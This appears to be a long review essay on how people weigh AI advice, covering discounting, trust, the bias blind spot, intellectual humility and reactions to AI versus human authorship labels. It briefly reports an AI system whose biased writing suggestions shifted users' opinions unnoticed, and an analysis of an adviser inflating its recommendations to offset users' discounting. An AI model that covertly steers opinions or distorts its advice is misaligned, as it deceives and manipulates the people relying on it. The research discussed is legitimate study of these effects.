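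The negative-leaning system's result is less impressive than it looks. The difficult grids were between 43% and 53% dark, so more than twice as many were negative as positive, and the system called them all negative. It would have scored well on them even without the participants' opposite bias. The accurate system's result is more striking, because people who saw its verdict still misjudged about a quarter of the difficult grids even though the system was never wrong.

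Biases can also combine when the answer is a category. Von Felten and colleagues told participants in their dengue experiment that the disease was very rare in Europe, and at first the participants took this into account. But they neglected the base rates of the other two diseases, choosing influenza about as often as the common cold although they had read that colds are much more frequent. Each participant judged 60 cases with a tool trained on balanced data and 60 with the tool trained on data with too many dengue patients. The researchers selected the cases so that both tools were right half the time.

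The dengue-heavy tool's advice doubled the odds that a participant would choose dengue over a cold, compared with the balanced tool's advice. As the cases went on, participants using the dengue-heavy tool also chose dengue more often before seeing its verdict. Participants using the balanced tool chose dengue and influenza less often over time, so unbiased advice seemed to reduce their neglect of base rates. The increase in dengue answers may come from the two biases reinforcing each other. Or participants who kept seeing dengue verdicts may have begun to suspect an outbreak, which would be a sensible inference even though the tool's advice was unreliable.

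The same participants rejected much of the biased tool's correct advice. When they were wrong and the tool was right, they switched to its answer in 12% of cases, compared with 55% for the balanced tool. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that people noticed the lopsided errors and stopped relying on the tool. But much of its advice was "dengue", and anyone who remembered how rare the disease is had a good reason to reject that answer.

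An adviser may also bias its advice on purpose. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) works out what an adviser should recommend if it knows that people will move only part of the way toward its advice. If a person's first estimate is 100, they give advice a weight of 0.4, and the adviser wants them to end up at 150, it should recommend 225. A person who has learned from the formula to trust good advisers more, and so adopts the recommendation outright, would end up 75 too high. The best weight therefore depends on whether the system reports its honest estimate or has already adjusted it for the user's reluctance.

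### How far people move

People typically give an adviser's estimate less weight than their own, which Yaniv and Kleinberger called egocentric discounting in 2000. A 2023 meta-analysis covers 129 data sets with 17,296 participants, mostly from experiments in which other people gave the advice. The average weight of advice was 0.39, but the true figure may be lower because studies in which advice had little effect seem less likely to have been published.

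Participants gave a weight of about 0.48 to advisers the experimenters described as good, 0.37 to those described neutrally and 0.32 to those described as poor. They treated unknown advisers almost the same as bad ones. The adviser's actual accuracy did not predict the weight once the analysis controlled for the description, but only about a third of the results included a usable accuracy figure.

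The usual benchmark for these experiments is a weight of 0.5 on the advice, which is best when both parties are unbiased and equally accurate, however correlated their errors are. With an equally accurate adviser, an average weight of 0.39 is only a small mistake, as the middle column of the table shows, and it even suits a fairly poor adviser. It reduces accuracy substantially mainly when the adviser is much better than the person, as AI systems now are on many questions.

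People may discount advice because they know their own reasons for an estimate and can't see the adviser's, or because they fear bad advice more than they value good advice. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* defends the habit on the grounds that, although participants in these experiments would earn more by taking more advice, trusting people too readily outside the experiments can end very badly. This may well explain where the habit comes from, but it doesn't make the habit accurate when the adviser is a tested tool with nothing to gain from misleading anyone.

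### Aversion and appreciation

Two papers reached opposite conclusions about whether people discount AI advice more or less than human advice, and the question has been in dispute since. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts became less willing to bet on it, even though it forecast better than they did. They called this algorithm aversion. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported algorithm appreciation, in which people gave the same numerical advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm instead of other people.

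The two findings are compatible because Dietvorst's participants had seen the model make mistakes before they chose whose forecasts to bet on, while Logg's participants mostly adjusted their own estimates without having seen the algorithm fail. The review *Advice from artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which people ranked American states by number of airline passengers and correctly judged an algorithm's advice to be better than their own opinion. So people may trust an algorithm at first and lose that trust once they see it make mistakes.

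Recent results with chatbots fit this account. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, for up to five minutes each. The chatbot argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. The researchers used the fifth to measure how much this record affected the participant's willingness to follow the chatbot.

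When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, a chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the accurate chatbot persuaded them 38% of the time and the misleading one 48%, so participants apparently could not tell the two apart. They relied heavily on the chatbot from the start, and feedback about its errors reduced that reliance. In another experiment with feedback, AI advisers persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

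People who lose trust in a chatbot that is always wrong are using good judgement, unlike Dietvorst's participants, who abandoned a model that was still better than they were. A high rate of persuasion also doesn't prove that people trusted the chatbots too much, because people who are guessing have good reason to accept advice from almost anyone. Jones and colleagues chose questions so hard that people in a pretest got only 47% right, slightly fewer than they would have by guessing.

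Liu and Sinchaisri found little sign of egocentric discounting in a forecasting game with 69 players. In some rounds, players saw recommendations from two AI systems, one presented as their organisation's and one as their own assistant. In those rounds, they gave their first estimate roughly a third of the weight, as someone would who considered all three estimates equally good. The sample is small, and the researchers supplied the advice themselves.

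A favourable opinion of an adviser does not always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants how they would split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers. The money was real, and the researchers told everyone truthfully whom they would be talking to.

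Participants rated the AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, by nearly one standard deviation on each scale. They then gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI system, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after talking to nobody. These differences were not statistically significant, though the sample was too small to exclude a real difference of a few pounds.

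The advice itself may be the reason. When advisers named an amount, the AI system suggested £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90. The AI system also endorsed the participant's plans in 87% of conversations, and advice that endorses a plan gives the participant no reason to change it. Ratings of trust are therefore a poor substitute for measuring the weight of advice. Because there is no correct amount to donate, the results also can't show whether people moved too little or too much.

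### When people know that the adviser is better

To find out whether people give advice the right weight, researchers need to control how good the adviser is. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) did this with 89 participants in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*. Participants watched a cloud of moving dots for half a second, marked the direction most of the coherent dots were moving and stated how confident they were. They then saw an artificial adviser's answer and its confidence, gave a final answer and learned the true direction. Answers within 10 degrees of the true direction counted as accurate.

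Each participant worked with seven advisers, spending 54 rounds with each. The researchers built the advisers from the participant's own results. One was 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant and another was 20 points less. Two were as accurate as the participant, but one stated more confidence and the other stated less. Two differed in how well their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and the last matched the participant in every respect.

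Because the advisers were on average as accurate as the participants, participants should have given the advice an average weight of about 0.5. They gave it 0.36, and gave even the more accurate adviser less than 0.5. They did give more weight to better advisers, but responded to differences in accuracy only about a third as strongly as they should have. Zonca and colleagues calculated this benchmark with a statistical model that made the best use of everything the participant had seen so far.

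Participants also gave nearly as much weight to an adviser that was, on average, more confident than they were as to one that was more accurate by the same margin, although the extra confidence was no guide to its accuracy. They made too little use of changes in an adviser's confidence from one round to the next, which often did indicate when it was right. They neglected their own confidence much less.

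The advice still raised participants' accuracy, from 42% to 51% on average. With the more accurate adviser, accuracy rose by 16 points but remained 6 points below what participants would have achieved by copying that adviser every time, and 12 points below the best possible use of the advice. With the less accurate adviser, accuracy stayed about the same. The table shows a similar pattern for a weight of 0.4, with a large but incomplete gain from a good adviser and no change with a poor one.

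The participants had noticed that the adviser was better than they were, but put the gap at about 10 points instead of 20. In a second experiment, Zonca and colleagues told participants the accuracy and average confidence of both parties before each set of rounds, to see whether this underestimate explained their use of advice. Participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.35, and their use of it came no closer to the benchmark overall. They still fell 4 points short of the better adviser.

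Zonca and colleagues attribute the loss partly to egocentric discounting and partly to people's failure to apply what they know about an adviser in general to particular cases. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) compares this failure to thinking, a little too often, that an expert usually knows more than you do but not in this case. The same temptation makes Lange's exceptions to deference easy to misuse.

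The third of participants who used the advice best gained 13 points on average, while the third who used it worst gained between 0 and 2 points from most advisers. Overconfident participants discounted the advice more. The task was a simple perceptual one and the advisers gave no arguments, so the exact weights may not carry over to a conversation with a chatbot. But the design also removed several of the usual reasons for discounting advice, since the advisers had no motives and the participants saw the right answer every time.

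### Whether the combination beats the better party

A combined answer can be better than the person's own and still worse than the system's. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people working alone, but they did about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than either the person or the system alone, whichever was better (effect size −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

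Combinations of humans and AI tended to outperform both when the humans alone were better than the AI system, but tended to do worse than the system when it was better alone. They lost accuracy in tasks that involved making a decision, and did significantly better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, though few of the experiments were of that kind.

A person who gives every adviser a weight of about 0.3 would produce much the same split. In the table, using that weight gives a more accurate answer than either party's own when the adviser is worse than the person or equally good, but a much less accurate answer than the adviser's when the adviser is better. This can only be part of the explanation, because many of the experiments asked for a choice between categories, where nobody can move 30% of the way. People can also lose accuracy by following the system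 in the wrong cases, even if they follow it often enough.

Later results mostly follow the same pattern. In Zonca and colleagues' experiments, the final answers were more accurate than either the participant's or the adviser's own answers when the two were about equally good, but less accurate than the adviser's when the adviser was better. In Shirasuna and colleagues' study, participants were far less accurate than a system that made no mistakes.

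The quiz teams that Gor and colleagues studied are the main exception, since they outscored the better of their two AI teammates. Feedback during the tournament may have helped them, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Zonca's participants received feedback after each of several hundred rounds and still gave the better adviser too little weight.

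## Why people miss their own biases, and what intellectual humility adds

In Zonca and colleagues' experiments, participants gave too little weight to a better adviser even after the researchers told them how accurate it was. People could correct this habit if they noticed it, but they notice bias more readily in other people's judgements than in their own. Psychologists call this the bias blind spot.

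### Looking inward and finding nothing

An example adapted from *Bias Blind Spot* (Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues, 2015) shows how people miss their own biases. Joan finds Rodger attractive and thinks he is an excellent speaker. If she wonders whether his looks have influenced her opinion, she searches her memory for signs that they did. She finds none, because people have little access to the processes that form their judgements, and she concludes that she is judging only his speaking. Her friends can't search her memory, so they go by her behaviour and suspect that she admires his speaking because she is attracted to him.

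The introspection illusion is the mistake of treating a search like Joan's as a good test. Her search would probably have found nothing whether or not Rodger's looks had influenced her.

Naive realism is the assumption that one sees things as they really are. According to *The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002), people who make this assumption expect other reasonable people to agree with them, and they usually explain disagreement as the result of bias in the other person. This breaks Christensen's independence principle, because they are using the disputed view as evidence against whoever disputes it.

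### Evidence for the blind spot

Pronin and colleagues gave 24 Stanford students descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.3 on average and the average American's at 6.8. Because students at an elite university might actually be less biased than the average American, the researchers asked 30 others to compare themselves with their own classmates. The gap shrank from 1.4 points to 0.8 and was statistically significant for only four of the eight biases. Some gap remained, even though the members of a class can't on average be less biased than the class average.

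Larger studies have found the same gap. *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings* (Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues, 2021) estimated it at about one standard deviation, based on three preregistered experiments with 969 people in Hong Kong and the United States. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) found a smaller gap of 0.40 to 0.45 standard deviations among 1,057 people.

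Scopelliti and colleagues found that more than 85% of the Americans they surveyed thought they were less biased than the average American. Only one of 661 participants claimed to be more biased than average, according to JBHE's *Almost Everyone Believes They Are Less Biased Than Their Peers* (2015). Many of the 85% may have been right, since roughly half of any group is less biased than the rest. But Scopelliti and colleagues also found that the size of a person's blind spot had little to do with how well they made decisions, so a person's belief that they are less biased than most people is weak evidence that they are.

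People also keep a flattering opinion of themselves even after reading about the bias behind it. Pronin and colleagues asked 91 students to compare themselves with other Stanford students on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average overall. The students then read that 70–80% of people do this, and predicted how objective measures would rate them. Only 19 of the 79 expected a less favourable rating than they had given themselves. Most of the others thought their rating was accurate, and some thought it was too modest.

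Pronin and colleagues assume that about half of the 91 people, or 46, could really have been better than average. In that case, at least 33 of the 79 were wrong. Even if all 19 who backed down were among those 33, another 14 kept a mistaken opinion of themselves just after reading a description of the mistake.

In a third experiment, pairs of students took a "social intelligence test", and the researchers then gave one student in each pair a high score and the other a low score, regardless of their answers. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the high scorer considered the test more valid than the low scorer did. Participants in these 15 pairs thought the score had influenced their partner's opinion of the test more than their own (4.3 against 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 7).

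Most of that difference came from the high scorers, who attributed their partners' complaints to the low score. But the complaints had some merit, because the researchers had made up the scores. A person can be biased and right at the same time, and so can an AI system. Evidence that a chatbot has a political slant therefore doesn't settle whether it is wrong on a particular question.

### Disputed causes

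In *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior* (2007), Emily Pronin and Matthew Kugler tested the role of introspection in judging bias. Participants reported that they judged their own bias mainly by searching their thoughts and motives, but relied more on how people generally behave when judging others. The researchers also recorded people thinking aloud about whether bias had affected an earlier answer. The speakers persuaded themselves that it probably hadn't, but people who listened to the recordings weren't persuaded.

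Mandel and colleagues only partly reproduced the difference in strategies. Their participants said they relied more on general behaviour than on introspection when judging both themselves and others, though the preference was weaker for themselves. Differences in how much people favoured introspection for themselves over others accounted for only about 1% of the variation in blind spots.

Another proposed explanation is that the surveys partly create the gap they measure. Participants have just read that people in general show a certain bias, so they may rate the average person as biased because the researchers told them so. They haven't been told how biased they themselves are. In the first of Mandel's experiments, 74% of participants rated the average respondent above the middle of the scale, but only 50% rated themselves above it. If this effect explained the whole gap, we would learn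 little about self-knowledge from the surveys.

The survey's wording probably explains only some of the gap between how people rate themselves and how they rate others. Pronin's second group of students also rated themselves on procrastination, fear of public speaking and the planning fallacy, which is the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. They considered themselves no better than their classmates on these. Chandrashekar and colleagues found that people rated themselves somewhat better than others on these three failings, but the gap was clearly smaller than for the eight biases. If the gap came only from reading that people have a failing, it should be about as large for procrastination as for bias. Survey wording also doesn't easily explain why high scorers saw so much more bias in their partners than in themselves.

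Pronin and colleagues suggest that people admit to procrastination because they can't help noticing it. People know when they miss a deadline, but nothing similar shows them that a speaker's looks have influenced their opinion of his speech. However, the biases people fail to notice also tend to be the ones they are ashamed of. In a survey, 76 airport travellers claimed to be less susceptible than others mainly to the biases that outside raters considered unflattering. These claims correlated more strongly with how unflattering a bias was (0.70) than with how hard it was to notice (0.42). Vanity may therefore matter at least as much as the difficulty of noticing a bias.

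### Intelligence and expertise

Intelligence does not seem to help people see their own biases. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012), in *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot*, found that none of the blind spots they measured was smaller in people with higher cognitive ability. If anything, the blind spots were slightly larger. Earlier studies had relied on participants to report their own scores on a college admissions test, so Mandel and colleagues gave people a short reasoning test instead. In both experiments, better reasoning correlated weakly (0.20) with a larger blind spot. Scopelliti's team had found no correlation.

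More able people may have some grounds for thinking they are less biased. In Mandel's second experiment, people who did better on the reasoning test were less susceptible to three of the six biases tested. However, this did not explain their larger blind spots. Some people have also misread the finding by West and colleagues as showing that clever people are more biased in general. *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, corrects this by quoting West and colleagues, who say that most biases weaken as cognitive ability rises.

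Professional experience can make a bias harder to admit. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers altered the listed prices of properties and asked people to value the properties. The altered prices swayed estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience as much as they swayed undergraduates. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but the agents mostly denied it and attributed their valuations to the property's features, the neighbourhood and their own professional judgement. Doctors make a similar mistake about gifts from drug companies, which they believe affect other doctors but not themselves.

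In a study that Requarth summarises, people used ChatGPT to answer questions from a law school admission test. Participants who knew more about AI were more confident about how well they had done, but judged it less accurately.

### "It isn't influencing me" and "I rejected it on the merits"

Requarth mentions a neuroscientist who asks an AI system for comments on her grant proposals. She isn't worried about its influence because her "mind is active" and she feels free to ignore the comments. Requarth admits to relying on much the same test, which is whether the AI's influence can be felt.

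In an experiment published in March 2026, participants wrote essays on disputed topics such as the death penalty while an AI system offered biased suggestions for completing their sentences. Their opinions moved towards the views in the suggestions, but most of them did not notice and called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. Neither warning them beforehand nor explaining the bias afterwards made a difference.

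Feeling uninfluenced is good evidence of being uninfluenced only if people feel that way much more often when it is true. Suppose that an AI system influences half of its users, and that 90% of the influenced users and 95% of the others feel uninfluenced. Then about 49% of those who feel uninfluenced have been influenced, compared with 50% of all users, so the feeling is almost worthless as evidence. It isn't a sign of influence either, and someone who feels uninfluenced may well be right.

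People who reject an AI system's view only because they dislike its conclusion will still remember finding a flaw in its argument. The estate agents could also give sensible reasons for their valuations, based on real features of the property, but those reasons did not show how much the listed price had influenced them.

A user can also reject everything a chatbot says and still be influenced by it. If a chatbot criticises the third paragraph of a draft, the writer may dismiss the criticism but still spend the next hour on that paragraph. Requarth points out that noticing a bad suggestion takes a different skill from noticing that one has begun to think about different questions. Experts can presumably spot bad suggestions in their own field, but he doubts that this means they can also notice when their questions have changed. Nobody has yet tracked scientists who use AI in their own work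 to see whether their thinking shifts without their noticing.

Naive realism can also lead people to treat disagreement as proof that the system is biased. Pronin and colleagues warn that both sides of a bitter political conflict would probably dismiss a neutral third party's verdict as biased against them. Both sides could react the same way to a balanced answer from a chatbot. AI systems do have biases, so the accusation may be true, but under the independence principle it needs evidence other than the disagreement.

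Carnegie Mellon University reports that in Scopelliti's research, people with a large bias blind spot were the most likely to ignore advice from peers or experts, and learned the least from training meant to reduce bias. The research concerned advice from people. The link between the blind spot and ignoring advice could be weaker with AI systems, because someone who thinks software is objective has less reason to blame its disagreement on bias.

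### What intellectual humility is

Intellectual humility is recognising the limits of one's knowledge and judgement and acting on that recognition. The philosopher Dennis Whitcomb and colleagues describe it as owning one's intellectual limitations, which involves paying proper attention to them and responding suitably, for instance by admitting a gap in knowledge instead of hiding it. Humility in this sense doesn't require a low opinion of oneself. A skilled radiologist who constantly doubts her reading of ordinary images is not paying proper attention to her actual limitations, which lie elsewhere.

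The psychologist Mark Leary and colleagues define intellectual humility in terms of recognising one's limitations and being open to revising one's beliefs. They and other psychologists measure it with questionnaires in which people rate their agreement with statements about their own openness and fallibility. A questionnaire takes a few minutes and lets researchers compare many people. However, it records what people say about themselves, while Whitcomb's account also concerns what they do when they encounter one of their limitations.

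### Whether humble people judge AI-generated text better

Earlier studies have linked higher humility scores to less belief in conspiracy theories, greater reliance on expert consensus and closer scrutiny of COVID-19 misinformation. Those studies mostly used texts written by people. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the link holds for text from an AI system.

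Ninety-nine students at a Polish university answered nine questions about their humility in matters of health. Each student then read one of three conversations about exercise and mental health, all generated with the language model GPT-4, and rated its credibility from 1 to 7. One conversation was accurate. Another contained moderate pseudoscience, such as the claim that exercise "detoxifies the brain". The third included the claim that contracting muscles generate electromagnetic fields which realign neural pathways.

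| Conversation | Average credibility | Correlation between humility and credibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate | 5.3 | −0.04 |
| Moderate pseudoscience | 3.7 | −0.39 |
| Strong pseudoscience | 3.4 | −0.46 |

Students with higher humility scores found the pseudoscience less credible, but their scores made no clear difference to how they rated the accurate conversation. Humility did not help students recognise that an AI system was involved. Rządeczka and colleagues conclude that humility makes people more critical of bad information without making them distrust everything.

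That conclusion is plausible but goes further than the data. Only 33 students read each conversation, so the true correlation for the accurate one could be anywhere from −0.38 to 0.31. A correlation at the lower end would almost match the result for moderate pseudoscience, and would mean that humbler students were also more sceptical of accurate information. The difference between the correlations for the accurate conversation and the strongest pseudoscience was not statistically significant. A combined analysis of both pseudoscientific conversations did find a significant difference, but the researchers call it suggestive.

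The study also didn't measure how much the students knew about health or science. Someone who has studied biology may be more aware of how much they don't know and also better at recognising nonsense about muscles. In that case, knowledge would explain both the high humility score and the low credibility rating.

Even if the filter is real, it helps with over-reliance but not under-reliance. Students who rate pseudoscience as less credible are less likely to over-rely on it. The experiment did not test under-reliance, since the students never stated a view that the AI system then correctly contradicted. Humility should matter most in that situation, because the person has to give up their own opinion.

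### The trouble with asking people how humble they are

A humility questionnaire relies on the same introspection that fails to reveal people's biases. Someone who rarely notices themselves clinging to a mistaken view can sincerely report that they are open to changing their mind, while someone who often notices it may score themselves lower despite knowing their limitations better.

More than 70% of the Polish students gave themselves the highest possible score for being open to new information and for being willing to revise their beliefs when the evidence changes. But when asked what kind of health information they preferred, about 60% chose sources that confirm their beliefs over sources that challenge them. The students rated themselves lower on questions that required them to admit a weakness, such as whether their health views could be as wrong as anyone else's. Answers to those questions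 also varied more, so the questions probably distinguish people better.

Mandel and colleagues measured a related trait, actively open-minded thinking, which is the willingness to consider evidence against one's beliefs and to take other perspectives seriously. People with higher scores had slightly larger blind spots in both experiments, with correlations of 0.16 and 0.19. Other research has linked higher scores to greater accuracy in a variety of judgement tasks. So someone can value open-mindedness, and even judge better because of it, without getting better at seeing their own biases.

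Measuring what people do after they make a mistake would be more convincing, and researchers can already do this with Schemmer and colleagues' method. People would not score higher just because they believe they are humble.

### General self-doubt and well-aimed doubt

Someone who has read about the blind spot may decide to trust themselves less about everything. Whether that helps depends on how accurate their adviser is. Suppose a person answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90% of one half right but only 50% of the other half, for a total of 70 right answers. One AI system gets 80% of each half right, and a weaker system gets 60% of each half right.

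| Policy | Right answers with the better system | Right answers with the weaker system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always keep one's own answer | 70 | 70 |
| Always adopt the system's answer | 80 | 60 |
| Adopt it only where one's record is poor | 85 | 75 |
| Adopt it only where one's record is good | 65 | 55 |

A person who doubts all their judgements equally and always defers gets ten more answers right with the better system but ten fewer with the weaker one. They do best with either system if they doubt only the judgements on which their record is poor. They do worst if they defer on the questions they are good at and insist on their own view elsewhere, so a humble attitude can do harm.

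To know when to doubt themselves, people have to know which kinds of judgement they get wrong, and feeling unsure is not a reliable sign. An estate agent probably feels most confident about valuing property, yet the listed price influenced experienced agents' valuations as much as students'. Scored answers to past questions, sorted by type, are a better guide. They would make other biases hard to overlook, just as missed deadlines make procrastination hard to overlook.

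Even then, people have to act on the scores. Pronin and colleagues remark that in their own experience, realising afterwards that a deadline was too optimistic doesn't stop them from making the same mistake with the next one.

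## Judging an argument by whether a human or an AI wrote it

People can misjudge an argument before reading it because of who they believe wrote it. To measure this, researchers give the same text to different groups of readers and change only the source label, a statement that a human, an AI system or both wrote the text. If one group rates the text clearly higher than another, the label is the cause. Comparing human texts with AI texts wouldn't isolate the label's effect, because the texts might also differ in quality.

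### When the source is evidence

Taking the source into account isn't always a bias. If a text recommends a drug dose that the reader can't check, the best guide is how often that source gets doses right. The reader can know this record before seeing the text, so using it respects Christensen's independence principle. A reader can also distrust machines before seeing the text, but that distrust isn't a record of how often the source is right.

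An argument is different if everything needed to judge it is on the page, because whether its conclusion follows from its premises doesn't depend on who wrote it. A reader who has found a fallacy (an error in reasoning) can judge the reasoning without knowing whether a human or an AI wrote it. But a reader who has found none may have missed one. Suppose that 20% of one source's arguments and 40% of another's contain a fallacy, and that readers never see a fallacy where there is none. The table gives the chance that an argument is flawed.

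| | Source with 20% flawed | Source with 40% flawed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reading | 20% | 40% |
| A reader who catches half of all fallacies finds none | 11% | 25% |
| A reader who catches nine in ten finds none | 2% | 6% |
| Any reader finds one | 100% | 100% |

The better people are at checking an argument, the less its source should affect their verdict. A label is some evidence about an item if the categories differ in reliability, as they do in the table, so *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) goes too far in claiming that a label supplies only a category and no evidence about the item itself. Readers often can't check an argument's premises, which can be false even when the argument is valid.

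### Leniency towards human authors

In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), Nahar, Tripto and colleagues tested how labels affect judgements of reasoning. They gave 505 Americans a short introduction to fallacies and then 32 comments on news articles. Half of the comments contained one of eight common fallacies. One commenter, for instance, argued that fear of snakes had long saved Nepalese lives, so people should stick to tradition. Participants rated each comment's logical accuracy from 1 to 5.

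The researchers gave four of the five groups a description of who had written the comments, and told the fifth group nothing about authorship. In fact, humans had written all the comments with AI assistance.

| What participants read about the author | Sound comments | Fallacious comments | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 |
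| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 |
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 |

Labels made no significant difference to the ratings of sound comments. Fallacious comments were rated almost a full point higher when participants believed that a human had written them, with or without AI assistance. The AI label made no significant difference compared with no label, so the participants' main error was leniency towards humans rather than harshness towards AI.

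One could object that "no label" is not a neutral baseline. Participants trusted the unlabelled commenter least of all, so perhaps they were being harsh to both the unlabelled and the AI comments. But these comments contained errors, and a rating of 3.35 places them between "somewhat" and "mostly" logically accurate, which is too generous whatever the baseline. Nor did the AI label cost the sound comments anything. (Some of the fallacies may be debatable, since even expert annotators often disagreed about the comments in this collection.)

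Nahar and colleagues suggest that participants relaxed when they saw a human label. Those who saw one spent about 25 minutes on the task, and the others about 28. That gap is small compared with the large difference in ratings, so readers may also have been more charitable to comments labeled human, for instance by supplying a missing premise. A general belief that humans argue better is a less likely explanation, because it should have raised the ratings of sound comments at least a little.

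Participants had little chance of noticing the error themselves, because they were about equally confident in their ratings of fallacious comments whatever the label. Their average confidence ranged from 3.79 to 3.90 out of 5.

Participants treated the labels "human with AI assistance" and "AI with human assistance" very differently. They took the first to mean human ideas that AI had polished, and the second to mean AI ideas that humans had refined. So readers will probably be less likely to spot the flaw in a chatbot's argument if someone presents it as their own, with a little AI help, than if the chatbot presents it.

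This is a single experiment using short comments, half of which contained fallacies, probably a higher share than people usually encounter. The effect is also much larger than in most similar studies, so the experiment needs to be replicated before anyone relies on the effect's exact size.

Asking an AI system to judge instead may not avoid the bias. Nahar and colleagues gave the same task to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found no significant differences between labels in the models' ratings of the comments. But *The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports a larger bias in AI models than in people when judging literary style. People chose an AI-written passage 13.7 percentage points more often when it was falsely labelled as human-written than when it was labelled correctly. For 13 AI models, the difference was 34.3 points.

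### Favouring humans or disliking AI

The idea that people favour humans more than they dislike AI goes back to Zhang and Gosline (2023), *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*. They asked ChatGPT-4 and ten professional writers at a large consulting firm to write short advertisements and campaign messages, sometimes alone and sometimes working from the other's draft. Readers saw no false labels. Some knew nothing about who wrote the texts, some knew only that humans and AI were both involved, and some knew exactly how each text was written.

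Zhang and Gosline found that readers rated a text higher when they knew that a human expert alone had written it. Knowing that AI was involved did not change their ratings. Without labels, readers preferred the texts for which ChatGPT-4 produced the final version, and with labels that preference shrank but did not reverse. The researchers found no sign that readers were simply impressed to hear that the authors were competent, since readers who knew about the experts and ChatGPT-4, but not who had written which text, gave no higher ratings.

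Other experiments have found that an AI label does lower ratings. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 British adults an article on universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. Half of them saw a statement at the end that ChatGPT had generated the article. These readers rated its accuracy 0.16 points lower on a 5-point scale. They were also slightly less interested in the policy, but no less likely to support it.

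These results fit with human favouritism if readers assumed that a journalist had written the unlabelled article. That is plausible, because about half the respondents, surveyed in mid-2024, had heard little or nothing about generative AI. They would then have favoured the unlabelled article as human work, and the AI label would have removed that advantage. In 2026, by contrast, Nahar's participants treated unlabelled comments much like AI ones. The same preference can therefore look like favouritism towards humans or aversion to AI, depending on who readers think wrote an unlabelled text.

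The lower accuracy ratings may also have been reasonable. Readers could not tell from the page whether 500 people in Wales received £1,600 a month, and chatbots do invent facts. Whether a drop of 0.16 was too much depends on how often ChatGPT got such facts wrong, which the experiment didn't measure. The drop was smaller among readers who had first seen a short explanation of generative AI, so unfamiliarity with the technology probably caused some of it.

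People also react to what they think a label means. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes an experiment in which readers judged headlines less accurate when they were labeled "AI-generated", whether the headlines were true or false and whether a human or an AI had written them. The researchers' explanation was that readers took the label to mean no human had supervised the work.

Favouritism doesn't explain every result, though. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust, even among people who already suspected it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an experiment in which an AI label made people trust Airbnb profiles less only if they believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. Nahar's participants were each told that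 all the comments had the same kind of author, so that experiment may understate how harshly people treat AI text online, where human and AI text are mixed.

### When the text matters more than the label

People may also prefer human advice because of how it is written. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) compared advice on eight money problems written in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and a member of an online forum. The facts, figures and recommendations stayed the same across the three styles. The 285 participants saw the advice with correct labels, wrong labels or none.

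Even without labels, participants rated the planner's style above the AI style on eight of ten measures, including clarity, trust and willingness to follow the advice. The largest difference, 0.60 standard deviations, was in how well the advice fitted the situation. Correct labels added little to this preference. When AI-style advice carried a wrong label, its ratings for fit and overall quality each rose by 0.42 standard deviations. But correct labels raised the rating for fit by almost as much (0.40), so some of that gain may come from having any label.

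Differences between styles were clearest when participants believed an AI system had written the advice. Kapadia and colleagues suggest that an AI label makes people read more critically, while an expert label encourages them to defer. Nahar's results suggest much the same about human labels, although this part of the financial study was only descriptive.

Readers preferred the AI system's style of relationship advice in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026). The study used 50 texts by people and 50 by GPT-4, all addressed to a friend facing a break-up and chosen because earlier readers had found them the most human. In the first experiment, with 641 participants, the AI texts scored 4.02 out of 5 for quality and the human texts 3.58. AI texts labelled as AI still scored higher than human texts labelled as human.

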